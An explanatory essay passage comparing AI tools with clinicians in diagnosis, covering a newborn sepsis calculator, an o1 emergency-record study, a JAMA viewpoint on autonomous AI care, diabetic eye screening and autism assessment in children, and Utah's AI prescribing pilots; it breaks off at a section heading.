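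Doctors in the trial didn't always follow the calculator's recommendation. They gave antibiotics to 40 babies when it hadn't recommended treatment and withheld them from 9 when it had. Their reasons are mostly unknown, but doctors who were worried about a baby evidently still treated despite a low score.

A less obvious risk is that staff examine the baby just as often but interpret what they see differently. Some of the Dutch investigators suggested that when the calculator showed a low risk, colleagues took mild breathing trouble for normal adjustment after birth and gave less support. Those colleagues may well have been right, but the same habit could distort the calculation. If a nurse who knows the risk at birth is low records fast breathing as normal, the formula multiplies the odds by 0.41 instead of 5.0, making the result 12 times lower. Kaiser's numerical limits for heart rate and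 breathing make this less likely. The nurse could also classify the baby before seeing the score so that it doesn't influence the classification, which is also why a doctor should examine a patient before consulting an AI.

The timing of the extra checks also matters. Of the 55 infected babies in Escobar and colleagues' lowest-risk group, 30 had no signs at any time in hospital and 22 first showed signs after 24 hours. The other three collapsed suddenly or had serious signs that the scheme didn't include. More checks on the first day would have found few of these babies, but checks on the second day might have found many of the 22 sooner. The calculator is valid only for the first 24 hours, whereas serial examination usually continues for 48. According to the Swiss guideline, more than 90% of babies who develop sepsis have signs by then.

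A hospital can use both. In Milan, Cavigioli, Viaroli and colleagues (2022), in *Neonatal Early Onset Sepsis (EOS) Calculator plus Universal Serial Physical Examination (SPE)*, combined the calculator with repeated examinations of every newborn. A less labor-intensive arrangement would give every baby a minimum number of checks over two days, with more for a high score but never fewer for a low one. If a baby looks ill, the decision should rest on the examination, even when the calculated risk is low. An ill baby with a risk at birth of 0.1 per 1,000 has a risk of only 2.1 per 1,000 once the illness is counted, which is below Kaiser's threshold for antibiotics. Yet MSD Manuals' *Neonatal Early-Onset Sepsis Risk Prediction* advises doctors to consider antibiotics strongly for any baby who appears ill.

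## AI diagnosis from emergency records

Kaiser's newborn calculator uses a few facts, including how the baby looks. A language model can read a whole emergency record and reason from it as a doctor would. The boldest argument for substitution is that models already reason better than doctors, so a doctor who checks a model's answers will tend to make them worse.

### o1 in a Boston emergency department

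Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, on the records of 76 randomly selected emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston. o1 and two experienced internal medicine doctors received the same text, available at three points in each visit, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

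Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) describe that text in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper. The percentages below are the final results.

| Point in the visit | Text from the record | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Age, sex, main complaint, means of arrival, first vital signs, and a nurse's note, urgency score and presumptive diagnosis | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
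| Emergency doctor's assessment | History, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | The admitting doctor's history, examination, assessment and plan | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Two other doctors scored each list from 0 to 5. The table shows the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning that they included the exact diagnosis or something very close. The scorers didn't know which lists came from software and could rarely guess. They agreed only moderately (kappa 0.51), about as well as Hooli and colleagues' examiners agreed on wheezing.

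At triage, o1 diagnosed 51 patients correctly, and the two doctors diagnosed 42 and 38. Its lead was statistically significant at the first two points but not at admission. Two doctors are a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the paper's other findings. An earlier version, o1-preview, included the correct diagnosis in its list for 78.3% of 143 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and ranked it first in 52%. It also chose the correct next test in 87.5% of the cases where doctors could score that choice.

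The model was less impressive at identifying dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. In a small set of teaching cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses from the triage information, which was not significantly better than doctors or the older GPT-4.

Much stronger models have appeared since. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on 546 emergency admissions to the same hospital, covering 12 diseases. Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed 91.7% correctly. In an earlier study, four doctors reviewed 290 of these admissions and diagnosed 77.6% correctly. The scores aren't comparable with o1's because the cases and scoring differed, but they leave little doubt that software can now outperform many doctors at diagnosing from a record.

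### The case for AI alone

The JAMA viewpoint of August 2026, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, goes much further than Brodeur and colleagues, who call for trials. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, wrote it with Neal and Vinod Khosla. Their argument has three premises:

1. AI already equals or outperforms doctors at five cognitive tasks: obtaining relevant information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
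2. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone at a task, it is also better than doctors working with AI.
3. The gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it lose skill.

They predict that AI alone will be ready for some clinical work, maybe a lot of it, by 2030.

Neal Khosla's company, Curai Health, provides virtual primary care. His father, Vinod, has invested in it and was an early investor in OpenAI, which makes o1. Both men would benefit if regulators let AI treat patients without a doctor. In a later article, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla discloses his investment in his son's start-up and describes the company as a service in which doctors supervise AI assistants. Curai therefore also earns money from doctors working with AI, an arrangement that AI alone will overtake, according to the viewpoint.

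### Who had examined the patients

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists some evidence for the first premise. In 159 simulated consultations, doctors rated history-taking favourably in 85% of cases for Google's AMIE system and 50% for human doctors. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as doctors, though the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The viewpoint acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and the cardiologist Eric Topol objects that AI's superiority in real practice "remains unproven", according to Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*.

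The o1 study partly answers that objection because its patients were real. But before o1 received anything, a nurse had seen each patient, measured the vital signs and recorded a presumptive diagnosis. By the second point, a doctor had examined the patient and written down their reasoning. o1 never had to find out whether an abdomen was tender or decide whether to check.

The two doctors o1 outperformed hadn't met the patients and were working from other people's notes, which is unusual for a doctor. The study therefore shows that o1 reasons better than they did from notes, but not that it would outperform the doctor at the bedside. However, o1 was already 12 and 17 points ahead of them at triage, so its lead didn't depend on having a doctor's examination to read.

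Researchers have tried to measure what the examination contributes by deleting it from the record. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell in two such experiments. *MedClarify* used 469 written cases. Bao and colleagues used Decision2Care, a system that gives a probability for each option instead of writing out its reasoning.

| Information removed | *MedClarify*, written cases | Bao and colleagues, emergency admissions |
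|---|---|---|
| Physical examination | 7.1 | 1.3 or less |
| Symptoms or history | 7.2 | 27.1 |
| Imaging | 16.6 | 24.4 for CT, 16.4 for ultrasound |
| Laboratory results | 19.8 | 9.9 for two pancreas tests, 1.3 or less for routine blood tests |

(In the last column, the figures for scans and pancreas tests cover only the patients who had them.)

Examination findings mattered more in an older experiment. In *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries*, Lim, Kang and colleagues (2025) removed one category of information at a time from medical exam questions and tested eight models. Leaving out examination findings or test results reduced accuracy most on questions from the US licensing exam, while leaving out the history reduced it most on a harder set of questions.

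Bao and colleagues' result deserves to be taken seriously because it is the most recent and comes from real patients. But it measures only what the written examination adds once the rest of the record exists, so it does not show, as it might appear to, that a hospital could stop examining emergency patients and lose almost nothing.

Just over half of the 546 patients had appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder, which doctors usually confirm with a scan. Doctors order the scan partly because the patient's abdomen is tender. The software can then name the disease from the scan report even if the tenderness is deleted from the record. Similarly, deleting the crackles from the records of the coughing children in Nepal would change little if the records included the X-ray, which was much stronger evidence of pneumonia. But without the crackles, the doctor might not have ordered the X-ray.

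The written history may also contain some of what the examination found. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* reports that hospital histories alone were enough to predict the diagnosis in 55.9% of cases, compared with only 40.0% for all the real examination results together. About half the histories mentioned a diagnosis, but deleting those words made no difference. Whoever wrote the histories evidently chose what to include with the likely diagnosis in mind. Bao and colleagues excluded admissions whose history disclosed the diagnosis, which removes the obvious disclosures but probably not the effect of this selection.

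The recorded examination was quite useful in the study. Decision2Care also predicted deaths, and one patient who survived was a man of about 52 with bleeding in the brain. Given only his disease, the system put his chance of dying within 30 days at 60%. Its estimate fell to 8% when the record also showed that his eyes were open, he was oriented and he obeyed commands, which someone had to check at his bedside.

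Pneumonia, which the Hangzhou paediatrician suspected, was one of the hardest diagnoses in the study. Even with the full record, the four systems got only between 37% and 53% of the 21 pneumonia cases right. The sample is small, and some of the misses may be less serious than they look because the researchers counted only the main diagnosis recorded for the admission as correct.

A better experiment would remove the examination before anyone chose the tests, let the AI decide who needed a scan, and include patients whom the hospital sent home. It would show how many unnecessary scans and missed illnesses result when nobody examines the patient.

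### Asking for the findings

An AI could avoid some of these problems by asking for missing information. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* quotes a doctor, Schwamm, as saying that AI has "no way to extract that information itself" from the patient. This is true of anything that requires touch, but too strong for the patient's history, since AMIE did well at asking questions.

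Knowing what to ask for and reasoning about the answer are separate skills. In *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to request the history, examination findings and tests themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, reached the correct diagnosis in 35% of cases, compared with 69% when it received all the information at once. Newer systems seem better at knowing what to ask for. Decision2Care also chose which findings to look up, and it began 95% of its work-ups with the physical examination, but a clinician had already recorded the findings it looked up.

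An AI should at least become less confident when information is missing, but the evidence on whether this happens is mixed. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a technical error gave models tiny, low-resolution copies of radiology reports. When models had only these copies and no scans, they sometimes made up diagnoses. The results for Decision2Care were better. When Bao and colleagues withheld the history, its accuracy fell to 59.4%, but it also classified fewer diagnoses as confident, and 97.5% of the confident ones were still correct.

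### Whether a doctor improves the answer

The second premise has a lot of support. Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened the AI's performance when the AI was better. A review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. The vignette trials by Goh, Everett and Chanda and their colleagues mostly fit this pattern.

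Emanuel argues in his interview with Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it will mostly introduce errors. Suppose the AI diagnoses 999 of 1,000 patients correctly and the doctor overrules it 10 times. Even if the doctor catches the one mistake, the other nine changes replace correct answers with wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 99.1%.

The arithmetic is sound, but no system in these studies was close to 99.9% accuracy. An AI that is right 87% of the time makes 130 mistakes in 1,000 patients, and a doctor who overrules it 10 times helps if more than half of those changes correct a mistake. Whether they do depends on what the doctor knows that the AI doesn't. The vignette trials gave the doctor and the AI the same information, so they support the premise much better when the doctor is reviewing outputs at a desk than when the doctor has just heard crackles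 that aren't in the record.

It also doesn't follow that AI should handle every case alone. Bao and colleagues divided the cases by Decision2Care's confidence. Of the 546 cases, 269 stayed with the system, which got 265 of them right (98.5%). The other 277, which would go to a clinician, contained 67 of its 71 mistakes. A doctor reviewing that second group would find an error in about one case in four, whereas checking the first group would mean reading 269 cases to find four errors. Reviewing only the second group is a better use of a doctor's time than following the World Medical Association's rule that a physician reviews every output, provided the confidence score works as well in other hospitals. Doctors could spend the time saved examining patients.

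### Losing the skill

The third premise claims both that AI is improving and that doctors are getting worse, and the evidence for the first claim is much stronger. On the same 70 published cases, GPT-4 gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 72.9% and o1-preview in 88.6%, so the gap between AI and doctors could widen even if doctors lost no skill.

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help spot growths. The doctors then used it for some colonoscopies and not for others. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI after its introduction with those done before it.

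The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer. Among doctors working without AI, the rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% before their centres had AI to 22.4% afterwards, according to HMP Global Learning Network. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

This was a retrospective observational study. After AI was introduced, colonoscopies were randomly assigned to use it or not, but the comparison between the earlier and later periods was not randomised, and other things may have changed between them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline. According to The Hospitalist, the fall was larger in centres that had started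 with higher detection rates. The researchers took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger fall could equally be chance, because centres that happen to have an unusually good period tend to drop back towards the average.

Other evidence is limited and mixed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) followed six doctors after their training. Those trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those trained conventionally. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later prospective trial, describes evidence as still scarce on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skill over time. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore plausible but not established.

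If the deskilling is real, it supports the viewpoint less than it seems to. Spotting an adenoma takes careful looking, which is much closer to examining a patient than to weighing a list of diagnoses. An AI that reasons alone will still depend on people to look, listen and touch, and it will get worse information if they lose their skill. Hospitals can also take steps against deskilling, such as having doctors work without AI on some days. The viewpoint presents the loss of skill as a reason to rely less on doctors, but it is at least as good a reason to keep them in practice.

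### Replacing the reasoning while keeping the examination

None of the viewpoint's five tasks is a physical examination. Obtaining relevant information comes closest, but the evidence for that task concerns conversation. Someone could therefore accept all three premises and still want every sick child to be physically examined.

If the boy in Hangzhou had come to a clinic run this way, a nurse would have counted his breaths, measured his oxygen, listened to his chest and entered "crackles". The AI would have recommended an X-ray and prompted the nurse to check whether his chest drew in when he breathed, which the nurse would have done. No doctor would have done any of the reasoning, but the boy would have had a proper examination that responded to what the nurse found.

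This arrangement would still have two weaknesses. The AI would depend on the nurse's judgement about a sign that even trained examiners often disagree on. The nurse would also have to notice things not covered by the software's fields, as Adam Hart did when he saw the dialysis catheter below his patient's collarbone. A nurse who only fills in those fields may miss such a sign, so the nurse needs enough training, time and authority to report it and get the plan changed.

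None of the studies of emergency records shows how well such a clinic would work for children. The patients in the o1 study went to general medical wards or medical intensive care, and the study compared o1 with doctors who specialise in treating adults.

### Treatment as the harder half

Critics of the o1 study also argue that diagnosis is the easier part of emergency care. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, notes in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model gave a second opinion on the diagnosis and did not make real-time decisions or manage the patient. Brodeur and colleagues largely agree, calling the emergency experiment a "proof of concept" and saying that emergency decisions are often about urgency, immediate treatment and whether to admit the patient, rather than the exact diagnosis. Brodeur told eWeek that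 a model could get the diagnosis right but also suggest unnecessary tests that might harm the patient.

The hospital had admitted all 76 patients, so the study couldn't test whether o1 would recognise who was safe to send home. For a three-year-old with a cough, whether to send the child home is often the most important decision, and a doctor can make it well without knowing which virus is causing the cough.

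AI also does very well at management, though, when it works from written information. In five written cases about treatment and next steps, o1-preview scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors using conventional resources and 41% for doctors with GPT-4. Bao and colleagues found that 88.2% of Decision2Care's drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% of the care the hospital documented on the first day. The clearest difference was in antibiotics for appendicitis (97.2% compared with 66.0%).

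Following guidelines more often isn't necessarily better care. Decision2Care selected appendix removal in all 147 cases of appendicitis that it diagnosed correctly, whereas the hospital recorded the operation in 92.5% of them. Some of the other patients may have been too frail for surgery or have refused it. The comparison also left out patients whom the software misdiagnosed, and nobody received the treatment it selected.

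The physician Sumant Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that scoring better on measurable steps of care doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites the Nairobi trial, where AI improved the records but had no clear effect on treatment failure. This is a fair reply to the viewpoint, but it is an equally good reason not to assume that doctors' extra judgement helps patients. Only a trial that compares patients' outcomes can settle the question.

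John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, argued for doctors by asking Axios whether people would really want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room if they had chest pain. Most people probably wouldn't, but that reflects their trust in AI, not which care is better. The viewpoint does cite one trial in which AI improved treatment for real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from doctors. Adjusting insulin depends mainly on blood glucose, which patients can measure at home, so a clinician's examination adds much less to that decision than it does for a child struggling to breathe.

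## Software that performs the test: eye screening and autism assessment in children

The best-established case of software replacing an examination also comes from diabetes care. High blood sugar can damage the vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, though early treatment often prevents blindness. People can have retinopathy without noticing any change in sight, so American guidelines recommend regular eye examinations for children with type 2 diabetes from diagnosis, and for those with type 1 once they are about 11 and have had diabetes for three to five years.

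Only 35–72% of young Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, according to estimates cited in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). An examination usually means another appointment and journey, and some families don't know their child needs one.

### A photograph and a result at the diabetes clinic

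In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, which was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. A trained operator, who doesn't have to be an eye specialist, photographs each retina twice. The software prompts the operator to retake poor photographs. Within a minute, it either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. The patient is also referred if three attempts don't produce a usable photograph. No specialist reads the images, so this is the kind of narrow task that the World Medical Association accepts that AI may perform independently.

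Wolf and colleagues tested the software in the ACCESS trial at two diabetes clinics in Baltimore. They randomly assigned 164 patients, aged 8 to 21 with an average age of 15, to two groups. The 81 patients in one group had the AI test during their clinic visit. The other 83 were referred to an optometrist or ophthalmologist and given a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered, along with a handout on how to get one.

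All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye examination. In the referral group, only 18 of 82 (22%) did so within six months, despite receiving a careful explanation. (The researchers excluded one patient who had joined another eye study.) Patients in the AI group had the test at the visit where they joined the trial, which makes the 100% less remarkable, but this convenience is the main attraction of testing in the clinic.

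The software found signs of disease in 25 patients, and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. This rate isn't directly comparable with the referral group's 22%, although Wolf and colleagues compare the two, because the 25 patients had just heard that they might have eye disease, while the referral group had heard only that they needed a check.

A trial in Tanzania offers a better comparison. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that, among people whose screening found disease serious enough for referral, 35.9% of those screened with AI support attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of those who had standard screening. Getting results immediately may explain much of the difference. Wolf and colleagues cite another study in which follow-up rose from 35% to 72% when patients got immediate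 results.

### The comparison that ACCESS didn't make

A clinic can also photograph the retina and send the images to a human reader. A reviewer in the trial's published *Peer Review File* thought this would have been a fairer comparison. It would also have separated the effects of two changes, since ACCESS both moved the test into the clinic and removed the specialist who reads it. Moving the test alone probably accounts for most of the rise in completed examinations, because patients have been tested once they are photographed, whoever reads the images.

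Wolf and colleagues replied that the quality of remote reading varies widely between services, and that nobody has validated those services against patients' outcomes as the FDA required for the AI. They also argued that remote reading is hard to expand because it would need more experts. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that software reads young people's retinas better than a good remote service.

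The evidence on accuracy is more limited in young people than in adults. The table includes an earlier study by the same group, *The SEE Study* (2021), which compared the software with the consensus of retina specialists in 310 patients aged 5 to 21. The likelihood ratios are calculated from the other figures.

| Study | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
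|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial for FDA authorisation | 900 adults | 87.2% | 90.7% | 9.4 |
| *The SEE Study* | 310 aged 5–21 | 85.7% | 79.3% | 4.1 |
| ACCESS, AI group | 81 aged 8–21 | 100% | 78.9% | 4.7 |

The software gave false alarms to about 21% of healthy young people and 9% of healthy adults. The studies used different standards for who had the disease, which may explain part of the gap. The sensitivity for young people is also very uncertain because only 4.2% of the patients in *The SEE Study*, about 13 people, had retinopathy. One more missed case would have lowered the sensitivity by seven or eight percentage points. In ACCESS, a retina specialist reread every image to make sure the software missed nobody. Judging by the published figures, about 10 of the 25 positive results were correct.

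### What 1,000 patients would gain and lose

Whether the software helps depends heavily on how many patients would otherwise see a specialist. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 young patients, of whom 42 have retinopathy, as in *The SEE Study*. The software would flag 36 of the 42, miss 6, and wrongly flag 198 patients without retinopathy. If 64% of flagged patients then see a specialist, as in ACCESS, the results compare with referral as follows.

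| | Referral, 22% attend | Referral, 50% attend | AI test in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients whose eyes are checked in some way | 220 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Patients who have a specialist's examination | 220 | 500 | 150 |
| Patients with retinopathy who reach a specialist | 9 | 21 | 23 |

The AI test gets more than twice as many patients with retinopathy to a specialist when only 22% of patients act on a referral, but hardly any more when half of them do. The 22% counts only visits within six months, and some of the other patients would presumably have gone later, since 79% of the trial's participants had had an eye examination before. A clinic should therefore find out its own attendance rate before it expects the benefit that ACCESS found.

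The AI test has an advantage that the table doesn't show. The clinic would know the names of the other 13 patients who had retinopathy and a positive result but hadn't yet seen a specialist, so it could keep calling them. After an ordinary referral, the clinic doesn't know which of the patients who never saw the specialist have retinopathy.

Replacing the specialist's first look is defensible here because the software looks for one disease in a standard image, and a prospective trial tested it in adults before it went on sale. Patients who test positive are referred to someone who can examine the eye, so most false alarms lead to an unnecessary appointment for the family. Retinopathy also usually develops over years, so a missed early case is less dangerous than a missed pneumonia if the patient returns for the next test. Many patients wouldn't have had an eye examination without the software.

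For patients who would otherwise have seen a specialist, the software replaces a better examination. A specialist who examines the whole eye may also find a cataract, or notice that a child needs glasses. FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)* warns patients not to rely on the software to detect any other disease. Digital Diagnostics' product page, *LumineticsCore*, states that the test does not replace a full eye examination and that anyone with blurred vision should see an eye doctor right away. ACCESS can't show how much this matters, because it excluded patients with known cataracts or retinal disease.

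A normal result could also make families less likely to arrange a full examination. In the trial's survey, 57% of the AI group said they would be likely to choose a specialist's examination next time, compared with 80% of those in the referral group who had just had one. The groups were small, and the difference could be due to chance. It would still be better for clinics to tell parents that the software has checked for diabetic retinopathy, not that their child's eyes are healthy.

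### Still authorised only for adults

The FDA has authorised LumineticsCore only for patients aged 22 or older, so everyone in the ACCESS trial was too young for it. Digital Diagnostics still gives 22 as the minimum age, and the 510k Database lists no clearance for the company after 2022.

Its competitors EyeArt and AEYE-DS also have FDA authorisation only for adults, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology and Innolitics' *K221183* respectively. Fierce Biotech reported in July 2026 that a newer system, iPredict-DR, is for adults too.

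Wolf and colleagues told their reviewers that the FDA had asked for a larger trial in young people. Johns Hopkins University's *ACCESS 2* describes this trial, which aims to recruit up to 500 patients aged 8 to 21 and was still enrolling in April 2026. Evidence on children takes a long time to collect because few young patients have retinopathy. At the rate in *The SEE Study*, 500 patients would include only about 21 with the condition, so the researchers are also recruiting young people who already have the diagnosis. Patel, Bromberger and colleagues (2024) reported in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Eye Exams Mitigates Disparities in Screening Completion* that 98–99% of the first 380 participants completed the test, but they gave no accuracy results. They also disclose that Michael Abràmoff, an author of both their paper and ACCESS, sits on the board of Digital Diagnostics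 and owns shares in it.

Doctors in the US may generally use an authorised device off-label, that is, for patients outside its indicated use, and some hospitals already do. Cincinnati Children's began testing LumineticsCore in October 2022 and adopted it for routine care in November 2023, according to the hospital's article *An Integral Part of Management*. Ophthalmologists reread the images at first, but stopped after what the hospital calls hundreds of successful results.

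Here the software fully replaces the specialist's reading in children, using a device authorised for adults. This may well be better for them than the previous arrangement, under which only about half were screened. But rereading hundreds of images is less reassuring about missed disease than it seems, because 300 images from typical young patients would include only about 13 with retinopathy. The hospital could have a specialist keep rereading a sample of the normal results, because nobody else will check those for a year.

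### An autism device that needs the clinician

In 2021, the FDA authorised Cognoa's Canvas Dx as an aid to diagnosing autism in children between 18 months and six years old when a parent or clinician is concerned about their development. Families need faster access to diagnosis. At Children's National Hospital in Washington, they were waiting more than a year for an autism evaluation, according to *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026).

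Canvas Dx combines three sources of information:

- **The parent:** a questionnaire that takes about five minutes.
- **Home videos:** two short recordings of the child, which an analyst watches in order to answer a set of questions.
- **The clinician:** a questionnaire that takes about ten minutes, based on observing and interacting with the child.

A machine-learning model then classifies the child as positive or negative for autism, or gives an indeterminate result when it can't make a confident prediction. *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* describes an indeterminate result as the device abstaining.

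When the device does give a result, it is usually correct. *Digital Mental Health*, a review of FDA-authorised products, describes a study of 425 children, 29% of whom had autism. A positive result was correct 80.8% of the time and a negative one 98.3% of the time. In a later analysis of 254 children in ordinary use, the figures were 92.4% and 97.6%.

These percentages leave out the 37% of those 254 children who got no answer. That share used to be higher. *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses* reports that Cognoa changed the model's thresholds in 2023 so that it would give a definite result more often. Withholding an answer is sensible, but it also makes a device look more accurate, because the difficult cases are left out of its accuracy figures.

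An indeterminate result still provides some information, because the device grades it as low, moderate or high. In the data that Cognoa used to set these grades, 26.8% of all the children had autism, compared with 5% of those graded low, 25% of those graded moderate and 35% of those graded high. A low grade is therefore quite reassuring, but a moderate one barely changes the doctor's estimate of how likely the child is to have autism.

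Resnik and colleagues tried the device on 28 children at the Washington clinic. Its result matched the specialist's diagnosis for 20 of them, differed for 2 and was indeterminate for 6. Four of those six had another reported condition, such as a language disorder or general developmental delay.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as Resnik and colleagues partly acknowledge. The specialists could see the device's result before they made their diagnosis, so automation bias could have produced some of the agreement. Clinicians had also filled in one of the three questionnaires, so the device's output already reflected a clinician's view of the child. A doctor who fills in that questionnaire and then treats the output as an independent second opinion counts their own observations twice.

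### Why one device replaces a specialist's look and the other doesn't

The difference is due to what happens after a positive result, not to accuracy. In the example of 1,000 young patients, only about 15% of the eye software's positive results would be correct, far below the figure for Canvas Dx, though much of that gap arises because autism was much more common among the children tested with Canvas Dx. So many false alarms are acceptable for the eye software because a specialist examines the patients it flags. A positive autism result has no such check built in. If nobody reviewed it, it would become the diagnosis and might shape a child's therapy and schooling for years.

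The tests also use different inputs. Eye screening uses a photograph of the retina, which can be taken the same way in every clinic. Autism has no equivalent image, and clinicians diagnose it from how a child plays, communicates and responds to people. Canvas Dx can't work without someone observing the child, because one of its inputs is a clinician's questionnaire. Kaiser's newborn sepsis calculator also uses part of the examination as an input.

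The eye software gave a result for 97.5% of young patients in *The SEE Study*, so a clinic can easily send the rest to a specialist. But a device that gives no result in more than a third of cases needs a clinician who can take over. Even after a clear negative from Canvas Dx, a parent who was worried about a child's speech still needs to know what is wrong.

Companies also propose the use they want the FDA to authorise, so the line partly reflects what each company asked for, and it could move. A year's wait for an autism evaluation resembles the missed eye examinations that justified autonomous screening. There is a decent argument for letting a positive result start speech or behavioural therapy while the child waits, since some unnecessary therapy would probably do only modest harm. Letting a negative result remove a child from the waiting list would be much harder to defend.

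Canvas Dx may already be replacing some specialist evaluations, depending on who uses it. One of the Washington specialists said that it confirmed their impression without necessarily changing their decision, and thought it might be more useful to less specialised clinicians. If a family doctor uses it to help make a diagnosis that would otherwise have required a referral, the child still has an examination but may never have the specialist's hour-long evaluation.

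### When the evidence comes from adults

Researchers have measured how the eye software performs in young people, but doctors have no such figures for many other tools. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety* warns that tools developed for adults are not automatically valid for children. Its example is software that finds nodules in adult lungs, which may miss similar abnormalities in children because their lungs are still developing and disease can look different. One such tool worked better on children's CT scans when the images had thinner slices and a higher dose of radiation. A hospital could therefore make the software more accurate by exposing children to more radiation, but this would be hard to justify if a radiologist could read the ordinary scan.

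Small samples contribute to the gap. In *Promises, Pitfalls, and Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatrics*, Bhargava, Salomon and colleagues note that children's data sets become very small once researchers divide them by age. Several of the authors work for Cognoa, which sells a children's product, but the point is plainly right. A toddler and a teenager differ more than most adults do, and a study of "children" may include only a handful of any particular age.

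FDA clearances differ in the patient ages and uses they cover. The FDA cleared VisiRad XR, which marks possible nodules on chest X-rays, for patients over 21 and only as an aid after a physician has read the image. According to Imaging Technology News' *Pediatric Bone Imaging Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026), the FDA cleared BoneXpert in September 2026 to support paediatric radiologists with patients aged 2 to 21. BoneXpert estimates the maturity of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand.

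TytoCare (2026) announced in April that the FDA had authorised its software for detecting a bulging eardrum, a common sign of ear infection, in even younger patients, from six months old. The software analyses video from a digital otoscope that parents can use at home. It might have helped with the British girl whose ears one doctor thought were infected, but it detects only that one sign and could not have assessed her rash.

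A device labelled only for adults may work just as well in children, or it may give more false alarms, as the eye software does, or miss disease that looks different in a child's body. Without a study in children, the doctor can't tell which of these applies, and the output looks the same in every case. Software exempt from FDA review has no authorised ages, so the doctor depends on what the developer chooses to disclose.

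The radiology societies want every tool to have a specific label for use in children and, where applicable, a safety rating, modelled partly on the age ratings for films and video games. They also want companies to publish accuracy for separate age groups, and hospitals to pilot a tool on their own patients before relying on it. A hospital can do this by running the software silently, which means staff compare its results with the radiologists' readings but don't use the software's results to decide treatment.

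Ratings would help a hospital decide what to buy, but a doctor on a night shift is unlikely to look one up. The software could instead read the patient's age from the record and withhold its result, or show a prominent warning, when the child is younger than anyone in the studies behind it. That would also protect against a less obvious mistake, in which a hospital buys a tool for its adult wards and emergency department staff start using it on everyone.

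## Prescribing without a clinician's examination in Utah

When the eye software finds disease, a specialist examines the patient before treatment starts. Utah has permitted several companies to let software decide on treatment and send the prescription to a pharmacy. Doctronic's chatbot was the first, and it renews prescriptions that a clinician wrote earlier. Legion Health and August AI now have permission to do the same. Nolla Health's app, however, issues initial prescriptions for acne.

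State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set aside particular rules for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a pilot lasts up to 12 months and can be extended up to twice, and its main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

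### Doctronic: renewing a prescription

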